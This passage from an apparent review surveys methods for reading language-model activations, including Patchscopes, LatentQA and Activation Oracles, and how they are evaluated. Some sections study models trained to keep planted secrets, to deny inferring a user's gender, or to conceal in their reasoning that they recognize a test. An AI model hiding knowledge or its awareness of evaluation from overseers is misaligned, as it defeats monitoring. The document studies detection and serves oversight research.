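In the third experiment, the decoder had to describe people, places and organizations. The prompt gave three examples, such as "Syria: Country in the Middle East", and ended with the placeholder. Ghandeharioun and colleagues ran Vicuna 13B on names alone, took the state at the last token of each name, and inserted it at the layer it came from.

For "Diana, Princess of Wales", the decoder produced "Country in the United Kingdom", which describes Wales, from the states at layers 1 and 2. It described a title held by female sovereigns or queens consort at layer 4, and a title given to the wife of the Prince of Wales at layer 5. At layer 6 it named Diana and described her marriage and humanitarian work. Across the 200 most popular and 200 least popular names in a question-answering dataset, the descriptions became more like Wikipedia's over the first five layers and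 then slowly less so.

This is better evidence about early layers than the attribute results, because it depends on how the readings change across layers. The decoder and its prompt stay the same, and only the receiving layer moves up along with the source layer. The shift from Wales to Diana therefore probably reflects a change in the state as it takes in information from earlier words. The biographical details may not reflect such a change, because the decoder could supply them as soon as it recognized the name.

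The decoder also affects the readings before the name is complete. For "Will Smith", the first-layer state led Vicuna to write about the Smithsonian and Pythia 12B about the gunmaker Smith & Wesson. In each case the state probably held little more than "Smith", which the decoder completed with a familiar name.

Li and colleagues adapted this experiment to facts that only some of the models had been trained on. They fine-tuned a Llama model on profiles of invented people, with randomly assigned countries and hobbies, and read its states with an ordinary Llama decoder. At each of the first ten layers, the decoder gave the right attribute only 2% to 3% of the time, no better than when it read a model that hadn't been trained on the profiles. When the decoder had been trained on the profiles too, accuracy was 31% to 35% over the first seven layers, so correct descriptions depended on the decoder's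 own training. The early states may have held only the person's name, or they may have held the attributes in a form that the ordinary decoder couldn't express.

### Accepting any receiving layer

The attribute experiment counts a success if patching into any receiving layer produces the right answer. This is a reasonable way to test whether some Patchscope can extract the answer, but it gives a poor estimate of how accurate a single reading would be, because someone reading an unfamiliar state can't know which layer's answer to believe.

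Li and colleagues used the same rule with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. Accuracy on country currencies averaged 0.31 over source layers 1 to 15, but was 0.11 when they took states only from layer 15 and inserted them at a single layer (the paper also gives 0.09 for this setting). For the sports that athletes play, accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.16. The drop is not due only to fewer attempts, because the source layers also changed.

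They tested the effect of repeated attempts more directly on the invented people. They asked an ordinary model, with no inserted states, the same question as many times as there were receiving layers, using different random seeds, and counted any correct answer as a success. The model named the person's favourite sport in 19% of cases, against 24% for the Patchscope, and the favourite board game in 19%, against 27%. It had no access to the profiles, so its correct answers were lucky guesses. Both methods scored close to zero on favourite foods and drinks, which have many more plausible answers.

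The scores also varied between runs. When Li and colleagues ran the evaluation one item at a time instead of in parallel on several GPUs, accuracy on currencies rose from 0.31 to 0.40, and the average over six tasks rose from 0.38 to 0.49. Differences of a few points between a Patchscope and another method therefore mean little without repeated runs.

Counting a success if any layer works is even more generous when the source layer can vary too. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used a Patchscope to correct Vicuna's answers to questions such as who runs the company that created Visual Basic Script, where Vicuna knew each fact but often failed to combine them. The Patchscope answered 50% of these questions correctly, compared with 19.57% for the unmodified model and 35.71% when they told that model to think step by step. But they counted an answer as correct if any pair of source and receiving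 layers produced it, which allows 1,600 pairs in a 40-layer model, and there were only 46 questions. Choosing one pair using some of the questions and testing it on the rest would give a fairer estimate.

### The prompt and the placeholder

Li and colleagues also reworded the question in four ways, using layer 15 as the source. For example, they changed "The official currency of x" to "The monetary unit of x". Patchscope accuracy fell by only 1.4 percentage points on average, but it had been only about 10% before the rewording.

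The individual answers were less stable. For a source text about a New Zealand coin, the original prompt produced a statement about the United Arab Emirates dirham, and two of the rewordings produced statements about the Philippine and Dominican pesos. All three answers were fluent and about a currency, as the prompt requested, so someone who didn't know the source text could easily have mistaken any of them for a genuine reading.

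The placeholder can also appear in the answer. As Vicuna processed "Paris Hilton", the descriptions went from a type of pasta to Hilton hotels and, at layers 5 and 6, to the socialite. At layer 7 the decoder wrote "Placeholder for a variable or concept". Ghandeharioun and colleagues call this placeholder contamination. A state inserted at layer 7 replaces the "x" only from that layer upwards. The layers below have already processed the letter, and the decoder can still attend to their states when it generates further tokens.

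Contamination may also explain why descriptions became less accurate after layer 5, so the decline does not establish that information about who Paris Hilton is was missing from Vicuna's activations at layer 7.

Inserting every state at or near the bottom of the decoder avoids most of this interference, and Chen and colleagues insert theirs at layer 3. But a state from layer 20 has been processed much more than the states normally found at layer 3, so it may be in a format that the decoder wasn't trained to handle there.

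### Patching into a different model

A decoder that differs from the inspected model usually has a different activation format and often a different hidden size, so researchers train a map between the two models' activations. When Ghandeharioun and colleagues moved states from Vicuna 7B into Vicuna 13B, the descriptions of names generally improved. In the Pythia family, the smaller model gave better descriptions than the larger one, and moving states into the larger model helped less. For next-token prediction, the best combinations of layers matched the top token about 70% of the time for Vicuna and 80% for Pythia.

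The results were worse between model families. Li and colleagues trained an affine map from Llama to Ministral, a model of similar size, and tested it with one source layer and one receiving layer. Accuracy on currencies was 0.13, slightly above the 0.09 for Llama reading its own states. Accuracy on the countries that foods come from was zero, compared with 0.11 for Llama reading its own states. Given a state from a text about the iPhone, Ministral wrote a history of the National Cash Register Company. Li and colleagues say inadequate training may be the cause.

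A map can fit well and still produce states that the decoder can't use. Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, trained a linear map from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M. After scaling to a standard length, the mapped states had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 with the larger model's own. Given the same questions as the smaller model, the larger one included the right answer in 8.8% of its replies. That share fell to 0.25% when the mapped states replaced its own at one layer, and correcting their length raised it only to 0.76%. Reinserting the model's own states changed nothing, so the insertion itself didn't cause the drop.

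This was a harsher test than a Patchscope because it replaced the states for the whole question, and the models were small and rarely answered correctly even without the replacement. Zhang and Xin limit their conclusion to this setting. But their result shows why a failed reading across models is weak evidence about the inspected state, even when the map appears accurate.

With much more extensive training, a decoder can read states from a different model family. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) trains an adapter with about 241 million parameters that turns a state into a series of input vectors for the decoder. On questions about short texts, a Qwen decoder with 4 billion parameters read states from Llama-3.1-8B almost as well as a Llama decoder did, scoring 0.274 against the Llama decoder's 0.286 for word overlap with the reference answers.

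The decoders in that comparison were also fine-tuned. Another test kept the fine-tuned decoder frozen and trained only a new adapter for states from another model, which worked about as well as training both. However, the adapter's first task is to reconstruct the source text up to the position of the state, so good scores may mean that the decoder recovers the text and answers from it.

### Training only a small adapter

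Even within one model, a Patchscope can fail because the inserted vector has the wrong length. Pepper and colleagues give the example of a direction in Llama-3.3-70B that represents code that responds to events. Without training, the model described it as a small hill, a device that detects events, or a formal meeting, depending on how much they scaled the vector. With a small trained adapter in front of it, the same frozen model described event-handling code at all three scales.

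The simplest effective adapter, described earlier, only rescales the activation vector and adds a learned vector to it. When the activation is all zeros, the adapter makes the model write a generic description in the style of the training labels.

A frozen model with an adapter in front can do nearly as well as one with trained weights. Pepper and colleagues compared adapters placed in front of the model with small adapters trained inside its layers on the same data, as for an Activation Oracle. The internal adapters identified the right Wikipedia topic 81.6% of the time, against 82.9% for a full affine map in front of the frozen model. On descriptions of sparse-autoencoder directions, the internal adapters scored slightly higher, at 62.3% against 59.2% for the simple adapter in front.

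Pepper and colleagues also looked for intermediate steps. For example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct completes "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of" with "Athens", and the intermediate step is Plato. They chose 500 such questions that the model could answer immediately and whose intermediate step it could name when asked. With the simple adapter, trained on Wikipedia topics, the frozen model named the intermediate step for 91.0% of the questions, compared with 56.4% without the adapter.

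These figures count a question as a success if the name appears in any of the ten descriptions generated for each token at each layer. A 15-token question gets 4,800 descriptions over 32 layers. On questions where both methods succeeded, only 4.26% of descriptions named the intermediate step with the adapter, and 0.38% without it. The adapter clearly makes success more common, but the 91.0% does not measure the accuracy of individual descriptions.

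The decoder may also be adding the name itself. Plato can appear in the descriptions once the model has read "Republic", but the state might represent only the book, since a good description of the book would mention its author. Linear probes, which don't generate text, found the intermediate step for 85.6% of the questions when success at any layer and token counted, as it did for the decoder. This makes it less likely that the decoder supplied every name. But the probes matched states to text embeddings, in which a book and its author may lie close together.

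A prompt that mentions *The Republic* without asking about its author would help to settle this. If "Plato" appeared just as often in descriptions of that prompt's activations, its appearance in descriptions of the original question's activations would not be evidence that the model had used Plato as a step towards "Athens".

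## Evidence from decoders fine-tuned to answer questions about activations

A Patchscope inserts vectors into a frozen model at a point where the model received nothing like them during training. Barez and colleagues point out that fine-tuning the decoder on activations addresses this mismatch. Fine-tuning also lets researchers compare copies of one network trained to different degrees by giving each copy the same activations.

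### Latent Interpretation Tuning

In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) defined the task of answering open-ended questions about activations and trained a language model to do it. Their method, Latent Interpretation Tuning, resembles training a model to answer questions about images, but with activations in place of images.

Each training example combines activations with a question and its answer. Researchers first give the inspected model a control prompt, an instruction that assigns it a trait or a goal. Suppose the control prompt tells the model to talk like a pirate, and a user then asks for a dinner recipe. The researchers record the model's activations as it processes both texts. A separate language model, which also writes the control prompts, supplies a question about how the assistant will speak and the answer "like a pirate". That answer is based on the instruction, not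 the activations, so it would still count as correct if the inspected model had ignored the instruction.

A decoder given the states at the instruction's own positions could learn simply to copy the instruction's words. In some examples, Pan and colleagues therefore supply only the states from the user's message, or from the message and the reply. Attention has already carried information about pirates into these later positions, and the decoder has to extract it from the states there. This prevents direct copying, but the decoder may still learn to reconstruct the instruction from this information.

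The decoder starts as a copy of the inspected model. States from layer 15, about halfway up, replace the decoder's own states at layer 0 (the first layer, counting from zero), at placeholder positions in front of the question. Training leaves the original weights alone and adjusts a low-rank adapter $\theta$ to make the answer $a$ more likely, given the question $q$ and the activations $h$:

$$\min_\theta \; -\log p_\theta(a \mid q, h)$$

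Barez and colleagues list how well the decoder generalizes as an open problem. A decoder trained only on questions about instructions might do badly on questions about anything else.

### How an Activation Oracle takes in activations

Karvonen and colleagues kept the question-and-answer format but broadened the training. Their decoder's prompt contains the number of the source layer, one question mark for each activation, and the question. For three activations from layer 18 of a model that has read a film review, the prompt would be "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?"

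The decoder processes this prompt as ordinary text through its first two layers. After the second (layer 1, counting from zero), the procedure adds each activation $v_i$ to the decoder's own state $h_i$ at the matching question mark:

$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \, \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. If the decoder's state has length 10 and the activation has length 200, the activation is scaled down to length 10 before the addition. This lets one decoder read vectors from any layer without manual rescaling. But it discards the activation's length, so a tiny vector enters at the same strength as a large one, and the decoder can't use any information the length carried.

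Karvonen and colleagues add activations to the decoder's states because replacing the states, as Pan and colleagues did, became unstable during training. The states at the placeholders grew to 20 times their normal length when replaced at layer 0, and to 100,000 times at layer 1. For the largest open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, inserting activations at layer 0 lowered scores by 1% to 11%. For the two smaller models, the choice of layer made no difference to training loss, so Karvonen and colleagues did not test them further.

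The million training examples mix the three tasks listed earlier. Context prediction, which means predicting nearby tokens, needs no labels, so any web text or chat log can provide examples. The yes-or-no classification questions cover properties such as sentiment, tense and truth. The decoder should answer "no", for example, when given activations from "The city of Paris is in Italy" and asked whether the statement is true. The remaining examples are Pan and colleagues' questions about system prompts, the instructions that precede a conversation. Half of these supply only one to three activations instead of a whole segment.

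The examples are split equally among activations from 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the inspected model's layers. Training took about 10 GPU-hours for Qwen3-8B and 90 for Llama-3.3-70B. The version for Claude Haiku 3.5 replaces activations at layer 0 instead of adding them at layer 1, and it reads only one middle layer.

### One question from prompt to answer

One test uses versions of Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open 42-layer model, that play the word game Taboo. Each version gives hints about a secret word but never says it. Suppose the word is "moon" and a researcher enters "This is a demand, not a request. What is the word?" The model gives a harmless reply.

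The researcher records the model's state at every token of the prompt at about layer 21, halfway through the model. The decoder's prompt consists of the layer number, a question mark for each recorded state, and the question "What is the secret word in this text?" The rescaled states enter at layer 1, and the decoder's remaining 40 layers process them together with the question. The reading counts as correct if the decoder answers "moon".

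The decoder learned to read activations only from ordinary Gemma, not from any fine-tuned version, so it can't have learned the secret word in training. Neither the prompt nor the reply contains the word. In the currency example, the decoder could supply "dollar" from its own knowledge once it had identified the country. In this test, it can guess common words, but nothing in its weights links the fine-tuned model to "moon", so a success rate well above guessing must depend on the activations.

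Even so, the layer may not represent "moon" as a word. It might hold only the concepts needed for hints, such as night and tides, from which the decoder infers the word.

### What each kind of training adds

Karvonen and colleagues compared four versions of the decoder: the untrained model, one trained only on questions about system prompts, one also trained on classification, and one trained on the full mixture, which adds context prediction. This is the cleanest test of decoder capacity among the readouts so far, because it varies only the training and keeps the network, activations and questions the same.

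Across twelve combinations of model and task, the full training mixture gave the best result in ten and was within the margin of error of the best in the other two. Almost all the scores trended upwards as datasets were added, but the size of the gain varied a great deal. On the Gemma and Llama models with secrets, training on system prompts alone was nearly enough to match the best existing interpretability methods. On Qwen3-8B, the same training left the decoder poor at finding secret words, and adding the other tasks, especially context prediction, brought large gains. On facts about invented people that only the inspected models had learned, accuracy for the open models rose from about 5% without training to about 14% with the full mixture.

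The later gains show that much of the initial failure to recover the secret words from Qwen3-8B's middle layer was due to the decoder. A researcher who had stopped after the first dataset could have concluded instead that the layer barely encoded them.

Each added dataset also increases the number of examples, so Karvonen and colleagues ran a further test on Qwen3-8B with the total fixed at 400,000. They compared a decoder trained only on system-prompt and classification questions with one trained on all three tasks. The second decoder took 60% of its examples from context prediction, which left only 160,000 labelled questions, but it still did better on most measures. Training on the full million examples improved results further, so variety and quantity both seem to help.

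The control matches the number of examples but not the amount of text the decoder learns to produce. A yes-or-no answer is a single word, whereas a context-prediction answer can be dozens of tokens long. The decoder trained on the mixed set may have performed better partly because each example gave it more text to learn from.

Karvonen and colleagues also tried adding explanations of about 45,000 sparse-autoencoder directions to the training data, but the results were mixed and they left the explanations out.

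The choice of learning rate, the size of each training step, could also distort the comparison. On a test of reading a user's gender from a model's activations, the decoder trained only on system prompts scored 91% at the best rate and 65% at the next best, while the decoder trained on the full mixture was stable at all but the highest rate. Comparing the two at one badly chosen rate would make the additional data look more valuable than it is.

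The number of activations also affected the score. On Taboo, the decoder trained only on system prompts scored 4.4% when given the states for the whole prompt and 21.6% when given only the state at the token that opens the assistant's turn. Training on the full mixture, which added more than 900,000 examples, raised the whole-prompt score by about as much, to 21%.

### Near-chance scores without training

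The untrained decoder scored close to chance on seven classification tasks held out from training. The trained decoder did well with the same activations, so they must have contained enough information to answer. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that the untrained model was sensitive to the format of the prompt. It received a vector from the middle of a network, added to its second-layer representation of a question mark, and pretraining had not taught it that this combination stands for a text.

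A decoder can also score at chance because it gives the same answer every time. Suppose it assigns "yes" a probability of 30% when the right answer is yes and 10% when the right answer is no. It will always answer "no" and be right half the time on a balanced test, even though its probabilities separate the two cases perfectly.

Trained decoders can also rank cases well but classify them poorly. On a test of whether a model's reply was sycophantic (telling users what they want to hear), an Activation Oracle for Qwen3-8B had an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUC of 0.83. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Accuracy depends on the decoder's threshold for answering yes, whereas AUC depends only on the ranking.

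### Models with planted secrets

In 2025, Cywiński and colleagues built three sets of secret-keeping models and measured how well existing methods could extract the secrets. Karvonen and colleagues used the same prompts and compared their decoders' scores with the published ones.

On Taboo, which covers 20 secret words, the Activation Oracle was right 21% of the time, while the best interpretability baseline, which was based on the logit lens, was right 4% of the time. Words such as "gold" and "cloud" are in the lens's vocabulary, so it could have shown them if the states had been in a format it could decode.

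In another test, Llama-3.3-70B receives an extra instruction encoded in base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, and follows the instruction without revealing it. The Activation Oracle recovered the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best baseline, which was also based on the logit lens. Karvonen and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to extract the relevant phrase from the oracle's answers, which were too conversational for the scoring rule, and this step helped the oracle's score.

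The third secret is the user's gender, which the model infers but denies knowing. The Activation Oracle identified it in 97% of cases. The best baseline for this test used sparse autoencoders rather than a lens.

These comparisons are between whole procedures, not just two ways of reading one activation. The baselines used pipelines of up to four steps, tuned by hand for each task, while the oracle needed one question. Prompting was also competitive. Cywiński and colleagues had the model continue a user's message beginning "The secret is", and the oracle matched or beat this method on only two of the three tests.

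Karvonen and colleagues write that none of the secrets can be recovered from the prompt alone. That is true for Taboo, where the secret is only in the inspected model's weights, but less clear for the encoded instruction, because anyone with the prompt can reverse base64. A decoder that receives the state at every position might reconstruct the encoded text and then decode it. The higher score would then reflect the oracle's skill at recovering the input, and would be little evidence about whether the middle layer represents the instruction in plain form.

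Fine-tuning a model on one narrow subject can leave unusually strong traces in its activations. To guard against this, the training data for the Taboo and gender models was 90% ordinary conversation. But the models still differ from the originals in only one main way, and Karvonen and colleagues caution that realistic training changes a model in many ways.

### Reading the difference between two models

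A decoder can also read the difference between two activations. Karvonen and colleagues made six models by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B-IT to give risky financial advice, bad medical advice or encouragement towards dangerous sports. They ran each model and its original on the same prompt, a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. They subtracted the original's activations at the first ten tokens from the fine-tuned model's, and the decoder described the result. An investigating agent used ten of these descriptions, along with conversations with both models, to work out what the fine-tuning had been about.

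The baseline was the Activation Difference Lens of Minder and colleagues, which isn't a lens in the sense used here. It combines Patchscopes with steering, which means adding the difference to a model's activations and reading what the model writes. Both methods averaged about 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 2 means that the agent identified the domain, such as finance.

Both methods came close to the highest score available, so their tie doesn't show that the two readouts are equally good. Scoring higher required noticing that the model was misaligned or that something was wrong with it, but only one of the six models behaved badly outside its own domain. The Activation Oracle needed less adjustment. It used a single question that Karvonen and colleagues never revised, while the baseline's steering strength took about 100 trial runs to tune.

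If fine-tuning had barely changed the activations, the difference would be mostly noise, but the rescaling step would still amplify it to full strength. The decoder might then describe the noise as fluently as a real change.

### Which source layers the decoder can read

The decoder's accuracy on the held-out classification tasks was similar for activations from 25%, 50% and 75% of the way up the inspected model. It was also high at 33% and 66%, although the decoder had never trained on those depths, but much lower at 0% and 10%.

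The drop in the early layers has two possible causes, and Karvonen and colleagues expect both to contribute. Early layers may hold less of the relevant information, especially when the decoder receives the state at a single token, which does not yet contain much information from the sentence. These layers are also outside the range of layers the decoder was trained on. Training another decoder on early layers would help separate the two explanations.

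The constant accuracy from 25% depth upwards is equally hard to interpret. The inspected model may have computed, say, the topic of a news story by a quarter of the way up and retained it in later layers. Or the decoder may compute more of the answer itself when the state comes from a lower layer, as the two-layer decoder did in the XOR example.

On all three tests with secrets, accuracy was lower at 75% depth than at 50%. The decoder had trained on both depths, so unfamiliarity can't explain the difference. The secrets may be harder to read from the upper layers because the state there is closer to the next token the model will write, and these models avoid writing the secret. Karvonen and colleagues did not test this explanation.

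Later experiments found that other depths worked best. In a sweep over the layers of Qwen3-8B, results were best at about 62% depth, and giving the decoder activations from five neighbouring layers at once improved them. The best depth therefore depends on the task and on how the decoder was trained, and it doesn't mark where a model represents something most strongly.

### Confident errors and better training data

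Activation Oracles often give wrong answers, and their wording gives little sign of it. On Taboo, they name the correct secret word 21% of the time. Training rewards them for answering every question and never for admitting uncertainty, so they usually give an answer even when the activation contains little relevant information.

Repeated sampling can filter out some wrong answers. In one Taboo test with a single activation, 46.6% of answers were correct. Keeping only the cases in which at least 80% of ten samples agreed raised accuracy to 94.3%, but it left only 19.4% of the cases and discarded roughly three fifths of the correct answers. Agreement also measures the decoder's confidence, which can come from its own biases. A decoder that answered "no" to every question about sycophancy would pass this filter even when it was wrong.

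The AObench paper, which introduced a set of tests for Activation Oracles in 2026, attributes part of the problem to the training data. It argues that the questions about system prompts often ask for details that activations don't readily reveal, which rewards guesses and vague answers. The paper replaces these questions with ones based on the inspected model's own reasoning. A separate language model splits a written chain of reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the activations for that part.

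This dataset alone improved scores across AObench. The full recipe also included text generated by the inspected model, several source layers at once, and activations added at twice the usual strength. Overall, the developers describe the gains in capability and the reduction in invented details as marginal, and the reduction in vagueness as substantial. They warn that language models are poor judges of vagueness, so the vagueness result depends on an uncertain measure.

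The original Activation Oracle did clearly better with more activations in a backtracking test, in which the decoder has to explain why Qwen3-8B is about to abandon a line of reasoning. It averaged 1.26 out of 5 with one activation, 1.94 with 20 and 2.10 with 50. With 20 activations it roughly matched Qwen3-8B answering the same question from the full text, and with 50 it did slightly better. The extra activations may have revealed more of Qwen3-8B's internal state, but they also made the surrounding text easier to reconstruct.

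### A lens, a probe and an oracle on one hidden judgement

Most of these tests compare an Activation Oracle with results from other research. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) ran several readouts on one model at the same token position to detect whether a model recognizes that it is being tested, even if it never says so.

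To obtain labels, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to include the sign "§" in its reply whenever it recognizes a test, and to keep that recognition out of its written reasoning. They built every readout on the original model, so none had learned what the sign means. Each readout then had to predict from activations whether the sign would appear.

The Jacobian lens was scored by the probability it gave to words about evaluation compared with words about deployment (ordinary use). The linear probe was trained on reasoning in which the original model mentioned being tested. The Activation Oracle was asked whether the model believed it was in evaluation or deployment. The table gives the AUC of each method's best version at a position just before the model starts to reason.

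| Prompts | Jacobian lens | Linear probe | Activation Oracle | Same decoder, adapter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (conversations with real users) | 0.821 | 0.794 | 0.562 | 0.431 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.777 | 0.850 | 0.716 | 0.196 |
| EvalAwareBench (tests of evaluation awareness) | 0.657 | 0.512 | 0.702 | 0.294 |
| Triggers (tests of evaluation awareness) | 0.516 | 0.527 | 0.517 | 0.512 |
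| Median | 0.717 | 0.661 | 0.632 | 0.362 |

The lens, a matrix computed from average derivatives, had a higher median than the oracle, a language model fine-tuned to read activations, but the order isn't stable. BBH prompts begin with one of two words, and that word alone predicts the sign with an AUC of 0.973, so a readout could succeed on BBH without detecting any recognition of a test. Without BBH, the medians are 0.657 for the lens, 0.562 for the oracle and 0.527 for the probe.

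The readouts also differed in their inputs and number of attempts. The lens's score averages layers 24 to 58, while the oracle read only layer 48. Donnelly and colleagues report the best result for each readout, chosen from 22 lens scores, ten probes and 18 ways of questioning the oracle. A different word list for the lens gave a median of only 0.531, so the choice of words mattered more than the choice between a lens and an oracle.

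The column without the adapter shows that a low score from an untrained decoder can be misleading. Its median AUC of 0.362 is worse than chance, so the decoder tends to rank examples backwards. Reversing its answers would give a median of 0.638, slightly above the trained oracle's 0.632. The untrained decoder was therefore responding to something related to the label, but nobody without labels would have known to reverse its answers. When Donnelly and colleagues questioned the untrained decoder in the way that worked best for it, it reached 0.580 without any reversal. They conclude that the oracle's training added at most a little information.

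They also conclude that none of the methods reliably detects this kind of awareness, and all of them were near chance on Triggers. Timing may explain part of the difficulty. The sign appears in the final reply, so the model may recognize some tests only while it reasons, after the position where the readouts were applied. In those cases, even a perfect readout of the earlier state would fail to predict the sign.

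## Controls that separate the inspected model's knowledge from the decoder's

A correct answer can come from the inspected model's computation or from the decoder's own knowledge, as the currency example showed. Researchers can distinguish the two by removing the activations, or by asking about facts that only one of the two models has learned.

### Answering from the text alone

Li and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a source text and a question about it, but no activations. They compared its answers with those of two decoders built from the same model: a Patchscope, and a decoder fine-tuned with Pan and colleagues' method. The table shows accuracy on six tasks from earlier evaluations of such decoders. (The "rebuilt text" column belongs to the inversion test described below.)

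| Task | Text only | Fine-tuned decoder | Rebuilt text | Patchscope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.31 |
| Country a food comes from | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.21 |
| Position an athlete plays | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Sport an athlete plays | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Company behind a product | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Constellation of a star | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
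| Average | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.38 |

The text-only model and the fine-tuned decoder both averaged 0.64. With Ministral-8B, the text-only model averaged 0.68, the fine-tuned decoder 0.61, and the Patchscope 0.27. The scoring rule probably understates the text-only results, because it counts only answers within the first 20 tokens and an ordinary chat model often takes longer to answer.

In conditional probing terms, the activations added nothing on average to a baseline that included the text. Li and colleagues conclude that such tasks can show whether a model loses input information during processing, but not whether it adds its own knowledge.

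### Rebuilding the prompt from its activations

A decoder doesn't see the prompt, so it could answer this way only if it could first recover the text. To test whether it can, Li and colleagues trained separate models on 8.8 million web passages to reconstruct text from Llama's layer-15 states. They then gave the reconstructed text and the question to an ordinary Llama model.

Reconstructions from the states at every position were almost word for word, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with the original. Answers based on them were about as accurate as answers based on the original text, and again averaged 0.64. A decoder that only reconstructed the prompt and answered from it would therefore do as well overall as the fine-tuned decoder.

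This strategy fell 8 points short of the fine-tuned decoder on both questions about athletes. Reconstruction errors can't explain the gap, because the original text gave almost the same results. The fine-tuned decoder may have extracted useful information from the activations, or its shorter answers may have suited the scoring rule. A Llama model fine-tuned on the same question-answering data, but with text in place of activations, scored only 0.39 on athletes' sports when it answered from the reconstructed text, which counts against the second explanation.

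A single state preserves much less of the text. The best reconstructions from one state scored 13 on BLEU, and "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005". Answers based on these reconstructions still beat the Patchscope on three of the six tasks, including currencies (0.44 against 0.31), but did much worse on athletes' positions, sports and constellations. The Patchscope had an advantage, though, because a hit at any receiving layer counted. When the Patchscope used one layer-15 state and one receiving layer, inversion did better on every task except constellations, where the two were about equal.

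Li and colleagues also rebuilt the text from the states at layer 7, and the answers averaged 0.64, the same as at layer 15. Text inversion can therefore produce a flat accuracy curve across layers, like the one for Activation Oracles on classification tasks, whether or not the inspected model has computed the answer.

Matching scores don't prove that the fine-tuned decoder reconstructs the prompt, because it could read the attribute directly and reach the same accuracy by coincidence. One way to remove this uncertainty is to make the reconstruction visible. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) train one model to rebuild the source text from an activation, and a separate frozen model then answers questions about the rebuilt text. Across six kinds of text, this method recovered the gist up to 17.1 percentage points better than the strongest baseline, and details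 up to 9.3 points better. The second model never receives the activation, so it can't report a hidden judgement unless that judgement enters the reconstruction. Researchers could use a system like this to measure how much of an Activation Oracle's score is achievable by inversion alone.

### Facts that only the inspected model has learned

A stricter test uses questions whose answers are neither in the prompt nor known to the decoder. Li and colleagues created PersonaQA for this purpose. It contains profiles of 72 invented people, each listing a country and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. They fine-tuned copies of Llama-3.1-8B on 500 generated biographies and interviews per person. They then gave a fine-tuned copy only "My name is" and a name, and put questions about that person to a decoder that had not been trained on the profiles.

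The dataset has three versions. In the original, the attributes fit the name. In the shuffled version, they are reassigned at random, much as labels are in a control task. In the fantasy version, both the names and the attributes are invented. The table gives average accuracy over the six attributes.

| Version | Example | Text only | Patchscope | Fine-tuned decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Mohammad Aziz, from Pakistan, likes cricket | 15% | 23% | 33% |
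| Shuffled | Mohammad Aziz, from France, likes skiing | 1% | 12% | 4% |
| Fantasy | Gravos Brixuna, from Veloria, likes zephyrball | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On the original profiles, the fine-tuned decoder named the right country 72% of the time, twice the text-only rate. On the shuffled profiles, its accuracy on countries fell to 3%, but when Li and colleagues scored the same answers against the original profiles, 94% of the countries were correct. For example, the inspected model had learned that Mohammad Aziz came from France, but the decoder gave the country that the name suggested. The decoder had evidently recovered the name from the activations and guessed the country from it. Without the other versions of the profiles, its accuracy on the original ones would have looked like evidence of privileged information.

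Most of the Patchscope's 12% came from sports and board games, where repeated guessing does nearly as well.

Both methods scored zero on all six fantasy attributes. The inspected model had learned these facts. When Li and colleagues prompted it with phrases such as "x is from", it gave the right answer 50% to 92% of the time, depending on the attribute.

This check shows that the facts were in the model's weights, but not that they were in the activations. Processing "My name is Gravos Brixuna" doesn't require recalling a country, so the model may not have retrieved "Veloria". The decoder also had to write a word it had never encountered. Even a decoder that could read everything in the activations might have scored zero on this test, so the result is weak evidence that the method can't read privileged information.

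Another of their experiments used a prompt that did require the model to retrieve the fact, listing a person's attributes and ending with "Their name is". The inspected model had learned the shuffled profiles, while the decoder in the Patchscope had learned only the original ones. The decoder gave part of the right name 3% of the time with states from layer 20 and 14% with states from layers 30 and 31. When the inspected model had not learned the shuffled profiles either, the rate was zero. So some knowledge that only the inspected model had reached the decoder, although never a full name. It appeared mainly in the last layers, where the model was about to write the first name. Li and colleagues suggest that the logit lens may work better for this purpose.

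### Facts that only the decoder has learned

The reverse test gives the decoder knowledge that the inspected model lacks. Li and colleagues expanded the fantasy dataset to 200 people, with at most ten possible answers per attribute. They trained a decoder on profiles from this set and used it to read the activations of an ordinary Llama model that had not been trained on the profiles. A decoder that reported only knowledge stored in the inspected model should have scored zero.

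| Attribute | Decoder asked directly, without activations | Fine-tuned decoder reading ordinary Llama | Patchscope reading ordinary Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Food | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Drink | 0.73 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Music genre | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| Sport | 0.97 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Board game | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.50 |

Zero is too strict a standard, because the decoder can guess correctly. If an attribute has ten equally common answers, a single guess is right 10% of the time. The fine-tuned decoder gives one answer and averaged 27%. It beat the guessing rate by 2 points on countries, which it had barely learned itself, and by 35 points on food, which it had learned well. This is what we would expect if the decoder identified the name from the activations and recalled the profile. However, if some answers were much more common than others, always giving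 the most common one would also beat 10%.

The Patchscope's scores are much less informative because it had 32 attempts, one for each receiving layer. Thirty-two random guesses among ten answers would include the right one 97% of the time, so its average of 37% could easily be luck.

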